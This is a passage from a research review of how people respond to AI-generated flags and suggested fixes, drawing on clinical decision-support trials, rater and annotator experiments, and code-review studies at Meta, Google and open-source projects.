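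Systems that made recommendations had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than systems that did not, and recommendations remained one of four predictors of success when several features were analyzed together. A system counted as successful if its trial found a significant improvement in clinical practice. The review therefore measured whether doctors followed good practice more often, assuming the system's advice was good practice. It didn't measure whether doctors could tell a sound warning from a mistaken one. A system that led doctors to accept everything would do well on this measure as long as its advice was usually right.

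The 35 points also come from comparing different trials. The systems that made recommendations may have had other advantages, such as appearing automatically while the doctor was working. Fillmore, Rommel and colleagues (2015), in *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors*, warned that this kind of analysis can mislead and called for trials that test a feature directly. Kawamoto was a co-author.

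Later reviews disagree about the advantage. The table sets the 2005 result beside two more recent reviews that did not find it.

| Review | Comparison | Effect of adding a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Kawamoto and colleagues (2005) | Between different trials, 70 in all | Successful trials: up 35 percentage points (interval 8 to 58) |
| Van de Velde and colleagues (2018) | Direct, one trial in each of two analyses | Recommended care: down 0.4 points and up 1.0 |
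| Kwan and colleagues (2020) | Between different trials, 98 with recommendations and 24 without | Recommended care: no change (interval −4.4 to 4.5) |

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials that compared two versions of decision support head to head, the design Fillmore and colleagues wanted. Very few of them tested recommendations, so there is little direct evidence. The review notes that a 2012 review by Lobach and colleagues, like the 2005 one, found recommendations more effective than assessments alone. Lobach and colleagues compared different trials with one another, so other features of the systems may explain their result. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) covered 122 trials and 1.2 million patients.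 On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical starting point of about 39%. The size of the gain did not depend on whether the system made a recommendation.

Letting doctors carry out the recommended action inside the system did seem to matter. The gain was 4.4 points larger in trials with this feature (interval 0.9 to 7.9). The feature resembles a button that applies a suggested fix, and the result fits the idea that people accept advice partly because accepting is easy. But I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because it also comes from comparing different trials, and the feature dropped out of the final model, which kept only the type of patient, how often doctors already followed the advice and the size of the trial.

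Better compliance also had little visible effect on patients. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no results, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. This may be partly because many recommended actions are only weakly linked to the results that trials can measure. Even so, a software team that counts applied fixes can expect a similar gap between accepting advice and improving its software.

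Some alerts also suggest a different order. Medical Economics (2025) reported a trial in which doctors were more willing to switch when they saw several suitable alternatives. In a scenario about refilling an opioid prescription, they were nearly twice as likely to move away from the opioid when the alert listed several appropriate anti-inflammatory painkillers. An older study had suggested instead that extra options push doctors back to the default. For code review, the trial suggests that reviewers may be more likely to accept a flag with three good fixes than a flag with one. It doesn't show whether extra options would also make doctors switch when the original prescription was right, which is the medical equivalent of a spurious flag.

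### When refusing takes more work

Unlike the pilots, doctors reject most of the warnings they see. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that doctors override as many as 96% of alerts, most often because the alerts are irrelevant, trivial or repeated. Its analysis of 162 trials found that advice shown inside electronic records or ordering systems was less likely to work than advice delivered in other ways, perhaps because it competes with many other prompts. Reviewers could similarly learn to ignore a code review tool that raises many spurious flags, even if it attaches a fix to each one.

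Roshanov and colleagues also found that systems were more likely to succeed if doctors had to give a reason for overriding the advice. The odds of success were about 11 times as high, although the interval runs from 2 to 64. Van de Velde and colleagues found little or no difference in a few direct comparisons of systems that did and didn't require a response. If the effect is real, it could come from doctors thinking harder about the advice, or from doctors accepting it to avoid the paperwork, which Roshanov and colleagues call dangerous. Code review is similar to a milder degree, since rejecting a suggested fix also takes more work than accepting it.

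In one trial, a group of prescribers received a computer alert about the interaction between warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The alert blocked an order for either drug when the patient was already taking the other. To get past it, a prescriber had to enter a particular type of pneumonia as the reason and confirm that the patient still had it, or else phone the pharmacist. In the comparison group, pharmacists called the prescribers and recommended stopping the combination.

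Prescribers dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert and 13% of the time with the phone call. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. The alert was highly effective by the usual measure, the share of orders dropped, but those four delays would count as successes under that measure.

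## Experiments with raters and annotators

Raters, who judge AI answers, and annotators, who label data, produce only judgments, so any spurious flag they accept goes straight into a dataset and perhaps into a model. Researchers have tested several ways of helping them, from AI-written criticism to answers that software fills in beforehand. None of the experiments below gave one group flags and another group the same flags with fixes, but some come close enough to suggest what fixes would do.

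### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise short summaries written to answer questions about longer texts. Contractors then listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with a button that copied it into their own list for editing.

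Some writers made their summaries misleading on purpose and recorded the flaw they had planted. Labelers found 45% of these flaws with the critiques and 27% without. The writers accepted about the same share of criticisms of their summaries as valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without.

Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary while their share of all criticisms held steady, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this check had a planted flaw, so the experiment can't show how often labelers would have accepted criticism of a flawless summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor answer.

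Labelers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. In one randomly chosen example, a summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when they had actually taken her father. The labeler used the model's critique, marked the error as critical, and then rated the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer. This may have been a slip, but it is also consistent with rubber-stamping.

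Many of the critiques contained corrections. The one about the soldiers named the right parent, and another pointed out that a summary should mention that the story took place in a video game. Others only identified a flaw, such as a response containing a lot of unnecessary information. Most of the model's critiques were about missing information, and naming a missing fact nearly supplies the fix. No group saw critiques without their corrections, so it is unclear whether the corrections caused the gain from 27% to 45%.

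In another example, the flaw was real but some of the suggested fixes were wrong. A summary used "principals" where it needed "principles", and the model wrote five critiques of the word. The human judge marked the three that gave the right spelling as helpful and the two that said to add an "l" or an "a" as unhelpful. Those ratings were fair, since the judge was asked about the whole critique, but they added two rejections of a real flaw to the data. This is a single case, but it fits the prediction that people who judge a flaw and its fix together will confirm fewer real flaws when the fix is wrong.

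### Critiques of code

Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried the same idea on programs. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. For those who had help, the answer box already contained the critic model's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own.

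Other contractors then judged the finished reviews. Reviews by a person and the critic together covered serious problems about as well as the critic's own reviews, and much better than reviews by people alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's reviews, but more than those by people alone. So reviewers working with the critic removed some of its spurious flags but kept others that they would not have raised themselves, perhaps partly because deleting a comment took more effort than keeping it.

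As with the summaries, some comments included a fix and some didn't. One comment stated that a decryption function returned raw bytes and named the call that would convert them to text. Another identified a problem with a program opening its file only for reading, but proposed no change. A third criticized a program for importing an encryption library under the name "Crypto" and gave "Cryptodome" as the preferred name. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment on that program described an invented bug, but don't identify which. The naming comment is the more likely candidate, because the library normally does use the name "Crypto". If so, the comment included a fix for a flaw that didn't exist. The experiment did not compare comments with and without fixes, so its gains can't be credited to fixes either.

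An appendix contains the best test of whether the critiques improved people's judgment. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Because both solutions had critiques, they had to weigh real flaws against spurious complaints. The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs this hard but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also far weaker than current models.

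The researchers also had the critic comment on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The gap is partly a selection effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors of problems that weren't real, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no independent record of which answers were flawed.

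### How often people accept a bare flag

Estimating what suggested fixes add requires knowing how people treat flags without them. *MQM Re-Annotation*, by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025), provides evidence from professional translators. The translators reviewed existing error marks on machine translations and could keep, change or delete them. Each mark gave the error's category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and its severity, but no corrected wording. The marks came from another translator or from an AI system, and the translators weren't told which.

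In one document per language pair, the researchers also planted spurious marks. They randomly picked one or two words that none of three earlier translators had marked and labeled them as major errors.

| Languages | Source of the mark | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Another translator | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| Chinese to English | AI system | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
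| Chinese to English | Planted at random | 12.8% | 4.9% | 82.3% |
| English to German | Another translator | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| English to German | AI system | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| English to German | Planted at random | 24.8% | 4.4% | 70.8% |

Translators who changed a planted spurious mark, perhaps by lowering its severity, usually still agreed that something was wrong. Including these changed marks, translators accepted about 18% of the planted marks in one language pair and 29% in the other. Riley and colleagues had expected almost none to remain. A few translators accounted for much of the total, including one who kept 78.8% of the planted marks in the English-German document. The median translator kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other.

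These rates are probably a low estimate for AI flags in practice, because an AI's mistaken flag usually comes with a reason and a random mark does not. The researchers could test suggested fixes with nearly the same design. It already has professional reviewers and planted spurious flags, so they would only need to add a corrected translation to half of the marks and plant more believable errors.

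### Evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied what an AI assistant showed raters who were judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The assistant searched the web for each claim, and ten groups of raters saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.

The researchers focused mainly on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters. Search results and quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led raters to over-rely on it. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when raters who saw the evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the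 rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

None of the ten versions offered a corrected sentence. A correction seems unlikely to be as neutral as a quotation from a source. If a sentence dates a company to 1912 and the assistant changes the year to 1921, the rater knows the assistant's verdict before checking anything. A correction is also easy to look up, which might make up for this, but Jain and colleagues didn't test that.

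The benefits also disappeared as raters improved with practice. Even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made raters worse. Most experiments in this field run for a single session, so they could miss a change like this.

### When agreeing that something is wrong takes work

The effort of supplying a correction can affect whether people acknowledge an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

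In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, some workers could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to type in the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. Workers who had to type in corrections rejected fewer of both the wrong and the correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

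Accuracy did not fall because the drop in wrong rejections offset the rise in missed errors. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, the rate of wrong rejections must have fallen by at least a third more, in percentage points, than the rate of missed errors rose. In signal detection terms, the typing mostly raised the workers' threshold for declaring an error, without clearly changing how well they recognised one.

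A reviewer who sees a flag without a suggested fix is in much the same position as the workers who had to type, because agreeing that the work is flawed means having to repair it. A suggested fix removes that task. If reviewers respond as these workers did, they will accept more flags when a fix is attached, both real and spurious.

The experiment differs from review with suggested fixes, so the argument needs some care. The workers had no flag to agree with, because the AI gave them a figure and any objection was their own. Beck and colleagues also changed how much effort an objection took but never supplied the correction, whereas a suggested fix provides information as well as convenience. In code review, dismissing a flag can also take work. Where it does, a one-click fix makes refusal the only option that takes effort, which strengthens the default effect.

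Typing the correction may have been a check as well as a burden. A worker who must enter the right figure has to find it in the table, and may discover that the AI's figure was correct. That would explain why workers rejected fewer correct figures, but not why they missed more errors, which looks like avoiding work. Both effects were probably present. If so, supplying a fix would save reviewers effort but also remove a step that sometimes exposes a mistaken flag.

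Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them, so that no verdict creates extra work for the person who gives it. A review tool with a single reviewer could approximate this by hiding the fix until the reviewer has judged the flaw.

Workers rejected 82% of figures with a slip such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule in the instructions. One table showed a correct figure that looked wrong unless the worker knew two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. The instructions and the table were on the screen throughout, so the main problem was that workers didn't understand the rule. A suggested fix might help with swapped digits, where the reviewer can compare it with the right number, but would probably help much less where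 the reviewer doesn't understand the rule.

Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus did make people accept fewer wrong answers, but they earned it on each maze, whereas most of the emissions workers may have thought they had little chance of finishing in the top tenth. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong also had no lasting effect on workers' judgments.

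### Who catches the errors

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI accepted more errors.

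The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so some of their advantage may come from the high share of wrong figures in the test. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, as might happen with a good tool, a general readiness to reject figures would have lowered scores instead of raising them.

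Scepticism would also work differently in code review, where the AI flags possible errors. Someone who distrusts AI might dismiss more flags, both spurious and real. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a team should have its sceptics check AI flags, but it does suggest that two teams using the same tool could get quite different results.

### Labels that are already filled in

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of help, one resembling a fix alone and the other a flag with a fix. Eighteen clinicians from nine American medical institutions each spent about eight hours annotating doctors' notes. They had to mark every phrase that referred to a medical concept and choose the right label for it from more than 400,000. The work needs expertise because, for example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral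 stenosis, mental status or medical student.

With the first kind of help, the clinician marked a phrase and the software listed ten possible labels. This is like a system in which a person flags the flaw and the tool proposes repairs. With the second kind, the software had already marked the phrase and chosen its label, and the clinician could accept both with one click. The researchers varied how accurate the suggestions were.

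Clinicians given a list of labels usually noticed when it lacked a good one and searched for a better one. But when they expected the right label to be on the list and it wasn't, they tended to settle for an inferior one. When the software had filled in both the phrase and the label, they still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more hesitant to correct wrongly marked phrases and marked fewer additional phrases of their own. In surveys afterwards, they said they had been thorough.

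A wrongly marked phrase is similar to a spurious flag, and a wrong label is similar to a bad fix. The clinicians kept checking the labels but became slightly less careful about whether the phrases should have been marked, which is how judging flaws can turn into approving edits. The evidence is thin, because the study had few participants and the effect on wrongly marked phrases was small. The clinicians also had some reason to relax, because the software mainly filled in common terms with an obvious label, such as "hypertension". No group saw marked phrases without labels, so it is unclear whether the labels or the marks themselves caused the change.

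Clinicians' earlier performance on the task did not correlate with misplaced trust in the software or with loss of initiative. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, too, people who knew more were just as ready to agree.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled two datasets where the labels had no single right answer. Some of the workers saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they became more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Models scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from unaided people. On some labels, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are right, rose by as much as 0.56. A company that measured its own review tool against fixes its raters had approved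 could overestimate the tool's performance in the same way.

### Asking for a reason first

Requiring a written reason is one of the few safeguards that researchers have tested with both good and bad suggestions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, did so in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each, four sound and four flawed by design. The flawed ones recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

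The main comparison involved 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. About half also had to write a brief justification for every decision. The AI then made the revisions the students had accepted. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the two acceptance rates, with each group's decisions pooled, so they are approximate.

| Students' task | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | d′ | c |
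|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 81% | 65% | 45% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 32% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

When students wrote reasons, their acceptance of flawed suggestions fell by 24 percentage points, with declines for all four flawed types. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Writing reasons therefore made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just warier. The overall acceptance rate fell from 73% to about 64%, so a company that judged its tool by acceptance would have mistaken the improvement for a decline.

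Both answers required a one-sentence reason, which probably matters because neither answer let people skip the explanation. Doctors who have to explain only their refusals, as in some of the medical trials, may comply to avoid the paperwork, and the emissions experiment suggests that people similarly drift towards whichever answer takes less effort.

Requiring written reasons made reviewing slower. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time spent deciding was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without. Some students got round the requirement by accepting all eight suggestions. In the group asked for reasons, 15.6% did so, compared with 30.8% in the group that wasn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). In a third group, whose first screen offered a choice between accepting all, some or none, 32.3% accepted everything.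 Asking for separate decisions without reasons therefore seems to have done little to stop students from accepting the whole list.

Many of the reasons were superficial. Students justified flawed suggestions with remarks such as "it's reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice", and some repeated the suggestion's claim that it would improve the flow. Students who rejected the illogical reading of the results had usually spotted the error, but those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often just called the change unnecessary. Some gave the same reason for every flawed suggestion. So the requirement may have worked partly by slowing students down rather than getting them to reason well.

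Each suggestion combined a claim about the proposal with a way to change it, and students gave one answer to both. If a proposal did lack theoretical support, the made-up theory was a bad fix for a real flaw. Advice to restructure a proposal that was already well organized was closer to flagging a flaw that didn't exist. The experiment doesn't separate these cases. Every student also saw the suggested revisions, so the experiment shows how to make people more careful with fixes but not whether they would have judged better without them.

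## Trials and records from working code review

Companies that run their own review tools can try suggested fixes on thousands of real code changes and randomly withhold them from some engineers. Meta did this twice in late 2024 with its system that drafts fixes from human reviewers' comments. Most other evidence from working teams comes from records of which suggestions people applied, where fixes were not randomly assigned to comments.

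### Reviewers who felt obliged to check

In both Meta trials, Maddila and colleagues compared changes that carried no AI fixes with changes for which GPT-4o drafted fixes. A classifier first picked out "actionable" comments, those that called for a code change. The tool displayed a fix only if it compiled and passed the linters and tests, or if the reviewer had approved it. Any bad fix it displayed was therefore likely to look correct.

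In the trial that began in October, reviewers saw the fixes under their own comments. In the trial that began in November, the tool displayed the fixes normally to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them.

| Measure | October trial: reviewers saw the fixes | November trial: fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time a change spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
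| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |
| Actionable comments resolved by an applied fix | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Displayed fixes that authors applied | 19.9% | 21.3% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, and its text differs in a few places. The text gives the October increase in reviewers' viewing time as 5.5%, probably by mistake, since that figure and its p-value are the same as those for time in review. It also gives 18.9% where the table has 19.9%, and an end date for the November trial that is two days earlier.

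Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more fixes, even if reviewers only looked at them. Engineers told the company they felt they had to read and check the fixes before accepting a change. This is evidence against simple rubber-stamping, because approving a fix without reading it adds almost no time to a review.

But the reviewers had written the flags themselves, so they had no reason to doubt the flaw and only checked whether the fix did what they had asked. The trials can't show how the same people would treat a fix attached to an AI model's spurious flag. Extra reading also doesn't guarantee better judgment, and Maddila and colleagues measured time and acceptance but didn't count the wrong fixes that reviewers or authors let through.

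The November result is also uncertain, and a slowdown close to October's is still possible. The 95% intervals, calculated from the p-values, run from about −4% to 5% for time in review and from about −4% to 7% for viewing time. However, the engineers' explanation for the October delay makes it more likely that collapsing the fixes helped.

Authors applied about the same share of fixes in both trials. That share should have risen in November if reviewers in October had been stopping many bad fixes that authors would otherwise have applied, and fallen if the reviewers' apparent approval had been persuading authors. However, the comparison is between two periods, not two randomly assigned groups, and it could easily miss a small effect. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, or a tenth of all the fixes applied, so reviewers could have been stopping one bad fix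 for every ten that authors applied without any visible change in these rates.

Meta later replaced GPT-4o with two models trained on its own code, and gave each in turn to all its engineers. The share of actionable comments resolved by an applied fix rose to 16.1% and then to 19.8%. On a test set of 206 past comments, the share of fixes that exactly matched the engineer's own had risen from 59% with GPT-4o to 63% and then 68%. Code authors applied more fixes when the fixes were better, as would be expected if they were judging them. But dividing one acceptance rate by the other shows that the tool displayed a fix for about 50% of actionable comments with GPT-4o and 69% with the last model. About half of the improvement came from displaying more fixes.

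### Google's reviewers see the edit first

Google has reviewers check the model's edit before the author sees it, a step Meta removed. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a system that, like Meta's, turns a human reviewer's comment into an edit. The first version showed the edit directly to the author. The most frequent complaint during testing came from reviewers, who were uncomfortable with a model interpreting their comments and wanted to see its edit before the author did. They were particularly concerned about teaching, because new engineers at Google learn local conventions through code review.

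The second version shows the edit while the reviewer is still typing. If the reviewer rejects it, the author sees only the comment. If the reviewer does nothing, the author sees the edit labeled "Reviewed". The label therefore appears whether the reviewer read the edit closely or ignored it, and an author who trusts it may skip a check that nobody else has made.

Many reviewers used their veto. The approval rate for edits was about half at first and about two thirds later. (The paper reports 63.6%, but its other percentages work out to nearly 68%.) Reviewers who rubber-stamped edits would have approved nearly all of them, but the later rate probably includes edits that went through because the reviewer did nothing.

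Google's engineers had tuned the model to a precision of 50%, meaning that half of its edits exactly matched what authors had done in past reviews. Because reviewers could now reject edits, the engineers lowered this to 40% so that the model could suggest edits for more comments, though a larger share of them would be wrong. Reviewers let through much more than 40% of the edits. Some of the difference must be good edits that differed from the old ones, and some may be mistakes that nobody looked at. Frömmgen and colleagues don't report how much of each there was.

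Seeing the edit early also changed how reviewers wrote comments. Some reworded their comments to get the edit they wanted, and they could stop typing once it appeared. In one example, the model suggested the right check for a missing value after the reviewer had mentioned "check" and "null" but before they had named the variable. A reviewer who stops there leaves a vaguer comment than they would have written without the suggestion. This does no harm if the edit is right, but if it is wrong, the author has less information about what the reviewer meant.

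Maddila and colleagues concluded that reviewers probably shouldn't be responsible for fixing authors' code, and noted that Google hadn't reported how its approach affected review time. There is a case for either arrangement, since the reviewer knows what the comment meant but the author usually knows the code better. Neither company counted errors, so we can't tell from their figures which arrangement catches more bad fixes.

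### One system, several acceptance rates

Companies usually judge these tools by acceptance rate, but one system can have several. The table shows how often authors applied an edit in the two versions of Google's system. The two middle rows come from dividing the paper's published percentages.

| Applied edits as a share of | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers' comments | 4.9% | 7.5% |
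| Edits the model suggested | 14% | 15% |
| Edits that reached the author | 14% | 23% |
| Edits the author opened | 46% | 70% |

The share of all comments for which authors applied a suggested edit, Google's main measure, was about 50% higher with the second version. Most of the gain came from suggesting edits for 49% of comments instead of 34%, since authors applied almost the same share of the model's suggestions as before. The reviewers' veto seems mainly to have removed edits that authors wouldn't have applied anyway, though Google changed too much else at the same time to be sure.

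The 70% may overstate how much authors approved of the edits. The second version automatically showed authors a small preview, so they probably opened the full edit mostly when they already liked it. Almost all the edits they opened but didn't apply conflicted with other changes and needed merging by hand.

Acceptance also depends on how easy the edit is to find. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023) reported in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, the company's earlier account of the system, that code authors in the test release looked at only about 20% of the suggested edits. A more prominent button raised this to about 40%, although the later paper puts it nearer 30%. The button and an easier way to merge conflicting changes together helped double the share of comments resolved by an edit.

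Some of Google's other changes did improve the edits that people saw. Engineers hid edits that only deleted code and edits that "resolved" a comment by adding a note to do the work later. Hiding edits more than five lines from the comment reduced negative ratings from 8.5% to 6.7% of previewed edits.

Meta's acceptance rates are probably too low. Its engineers often copy a fix into their own editor instead of pressing the button to apply it. The system counts a copied fix only if its exact text appears on the expected lines of the final code, so it misses fixes that the engineer moved or edited, even by renaming a variable.

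### AI reviewers in open-source projects

At Meta and Google, a person flagged the problem, but the records that Zhong and colleagues collected from 300 open-source projects also include AI reviewers that both flag problems and write the fixes. The 278,790 review conversations contained 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 25,673 from people. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The gap was almost as large for suggestions about defects (16.7% and 53.7%) as for general improvements to the code.

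Developers adopted roughly 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people, but they didn't adopt about 73,000 other AI suggestions and 11,000 other human ones. People proposed code in 21% of the conversations they started, while AI reviewers did so in 57%, so part of the gap in adoption rates may arise because people write out a fix only when they are fairly sure of it.

Zhong and colleagues inferred adoption from the code itself. A later commit in the same pull request had to change the exact line the suggestion was attached to, the new code had to share more terms with the suggestion than with the original, and the change had to survive until the project merged the pull request. Suppose a shop's code wrongly says `if total > 50`, and the suggestion is `if total >= 50`. If each word, number and symbol counts as a term, a commit that changes the line to `if total >= 50` shares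 four terms with the suggestion and three with the original. The suggestion then counts as adopted if the change survives until the merge.

| What the author commits | Terms shared with the suggestion | Terms shared with the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if total >= 50` | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | adopted |
| `if total >= minimum` | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | adopted |
| `if not total < 50` | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | not adopted |

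The author in the last row agreed that the flaw was real and repaired it correctly, but the method counts the suggestion as unadopted. It also counts every suggestion in an abandoned pull request as unadopted, whatever the reason. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points, but both show that an unadopted suggestion is weak evidence that the flag was wrong.

The reasons developers gave for not adopting AI suggestions support this. Besides the 24.0% of sampled cases in which the developer applied a different fix, developers claimed in 11.2% to have fixed the problem, though no matching commit existed, and put the work off in about 8.5%. Together, these cases make up about 44% of the sample, compared with 28.7% in which the suggestion was incorrect, so developers seem to have agreed with many flags whose fixes they didn't use.

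This finding can't be extended to all unadopted suggestions, because Zhong and colleagues sampled only those that received a reply. At least 85% of conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the AI's first comment. Developers who didn't reply may have disagreed, missed the comment or dealt with the problem elsewhere.

Authority may also account for some of the difference between human and AI suggestions. Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, surveyed contributors to open-source projects in 2021. Of those who had received suggestions, 54.4% agreed that they were more likely to accept one from a member of the organisation that owned the project, while 8.8% said the same of a first-time contributor. Human reviewers often have a say in whether the project merges the code, so their suggestions are usually harder to ignore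 than an AI reviewer's.

Cursor's reviewer usually leaves out the fix, so comparing it with other AI reviewers gives a rough idea of how much fixes matter. If attached fixes strongly encouraged people to act, Cursor's comments should have led to code changes less often. Zhong and colleagues compared 383 conversations from each of seven AI reviewers and found no significant difference in how often comments led to changes between Cursor and the AI reviewers overall. But 99% of Cursor's comments concerned defects, compared with 40% for AI reviewers overall, so its flags may have been more serious, which could have hidden a benefit from the fixes.

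Adopted AI suggestions also added slightly more code than human ones, an average of 0.24 lines each compared with 0.09. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code, rose slightly after AI suggestions and fell slightly after human ones. These changes are tiny per suggestion and don't measure bugs. The differences may also reflect what people and AI reviewers choose to comment on, since a request for simpler code reduces complexity and a request for an extra safety check increases it.

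### Comments that contain code

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI reviewers that projects had installed through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated tasks. They used one language model to judge whether a comment contained a specific suggestion and another to judge whether later changes to the file addressed it. Their measure tracks agreement with the flag more closely than Zhong and colleagues' does, because it also counts fixes that differ from the suggested one.

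Developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. Among comments with a specific suggestion, developers were more likely to act on those with a larger share of code.

| Share of the comment that was code | AI comments addressed | Human comments addressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 71.2% |
| Up to 11% | 7.2% | 65.6% |
| 11% to 26% | 5.7% | 75.8% |
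| 26% to 52% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| More than 52% | 23.2% | 89.9% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that developers can copy and paste a concrete solution with little effort. That may be right, and it would fit the default effect, but differences between the tools could also produce much of the pattern. Developers addressed 25.7% of the specific comments from CodeRabbit's tool, which comments on particular lines and receives a detailed prompt of over 400 words, compared with about 6% for the other three tools together. If CodeRabbit's tool wrote most of the code-heavy comments, developers would have addressed those comments at a high rate even if the code itself made no difference.

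Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments developers would address, using 33 features of the comment, the tool, the project and the change. Among AI comments, the share of code in the comment was the third most useful feature. The model also took into account which tool wrote the comment, so differences between tools are less likely to fully explain the link between code and addressed comments. But a comment may contain code because the problem is small and easy to fix, which would also make developers more likely to address it. Some code blocks may only quote the existing code. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis finds associations, not causes.

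Authors who were newer to a project acted on AI comments far more often. Those with up to 124 earlier commits addressed 16.1% of the comments, compared with 3.3% for those with more than 1,013. Newcomers may make more mistakes that an AI reviewer can find. They are also less likely to know what the code should do, so they are less able to recognise a wrong flag or a deceptive fix. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

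A single "addressed" comment can involve earlier rejections of both the flag and the suggested fix. In one exchange, an AI reviewer said that a test of a data-loading function should also check that the first and last timestamps were preserved. The developer rejected the flag, replying that the test was sufficient because reducing the data naturally drops some points. When the AI reviewer argued that the overall time range still mattered, the developer accepted the flag but rejected the suggested exact comparison, since rounding would make it fail. The AI reviewer then proposed a check with a small tolerance, and the developer adopted a change.

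### Reviewers who pass comments on

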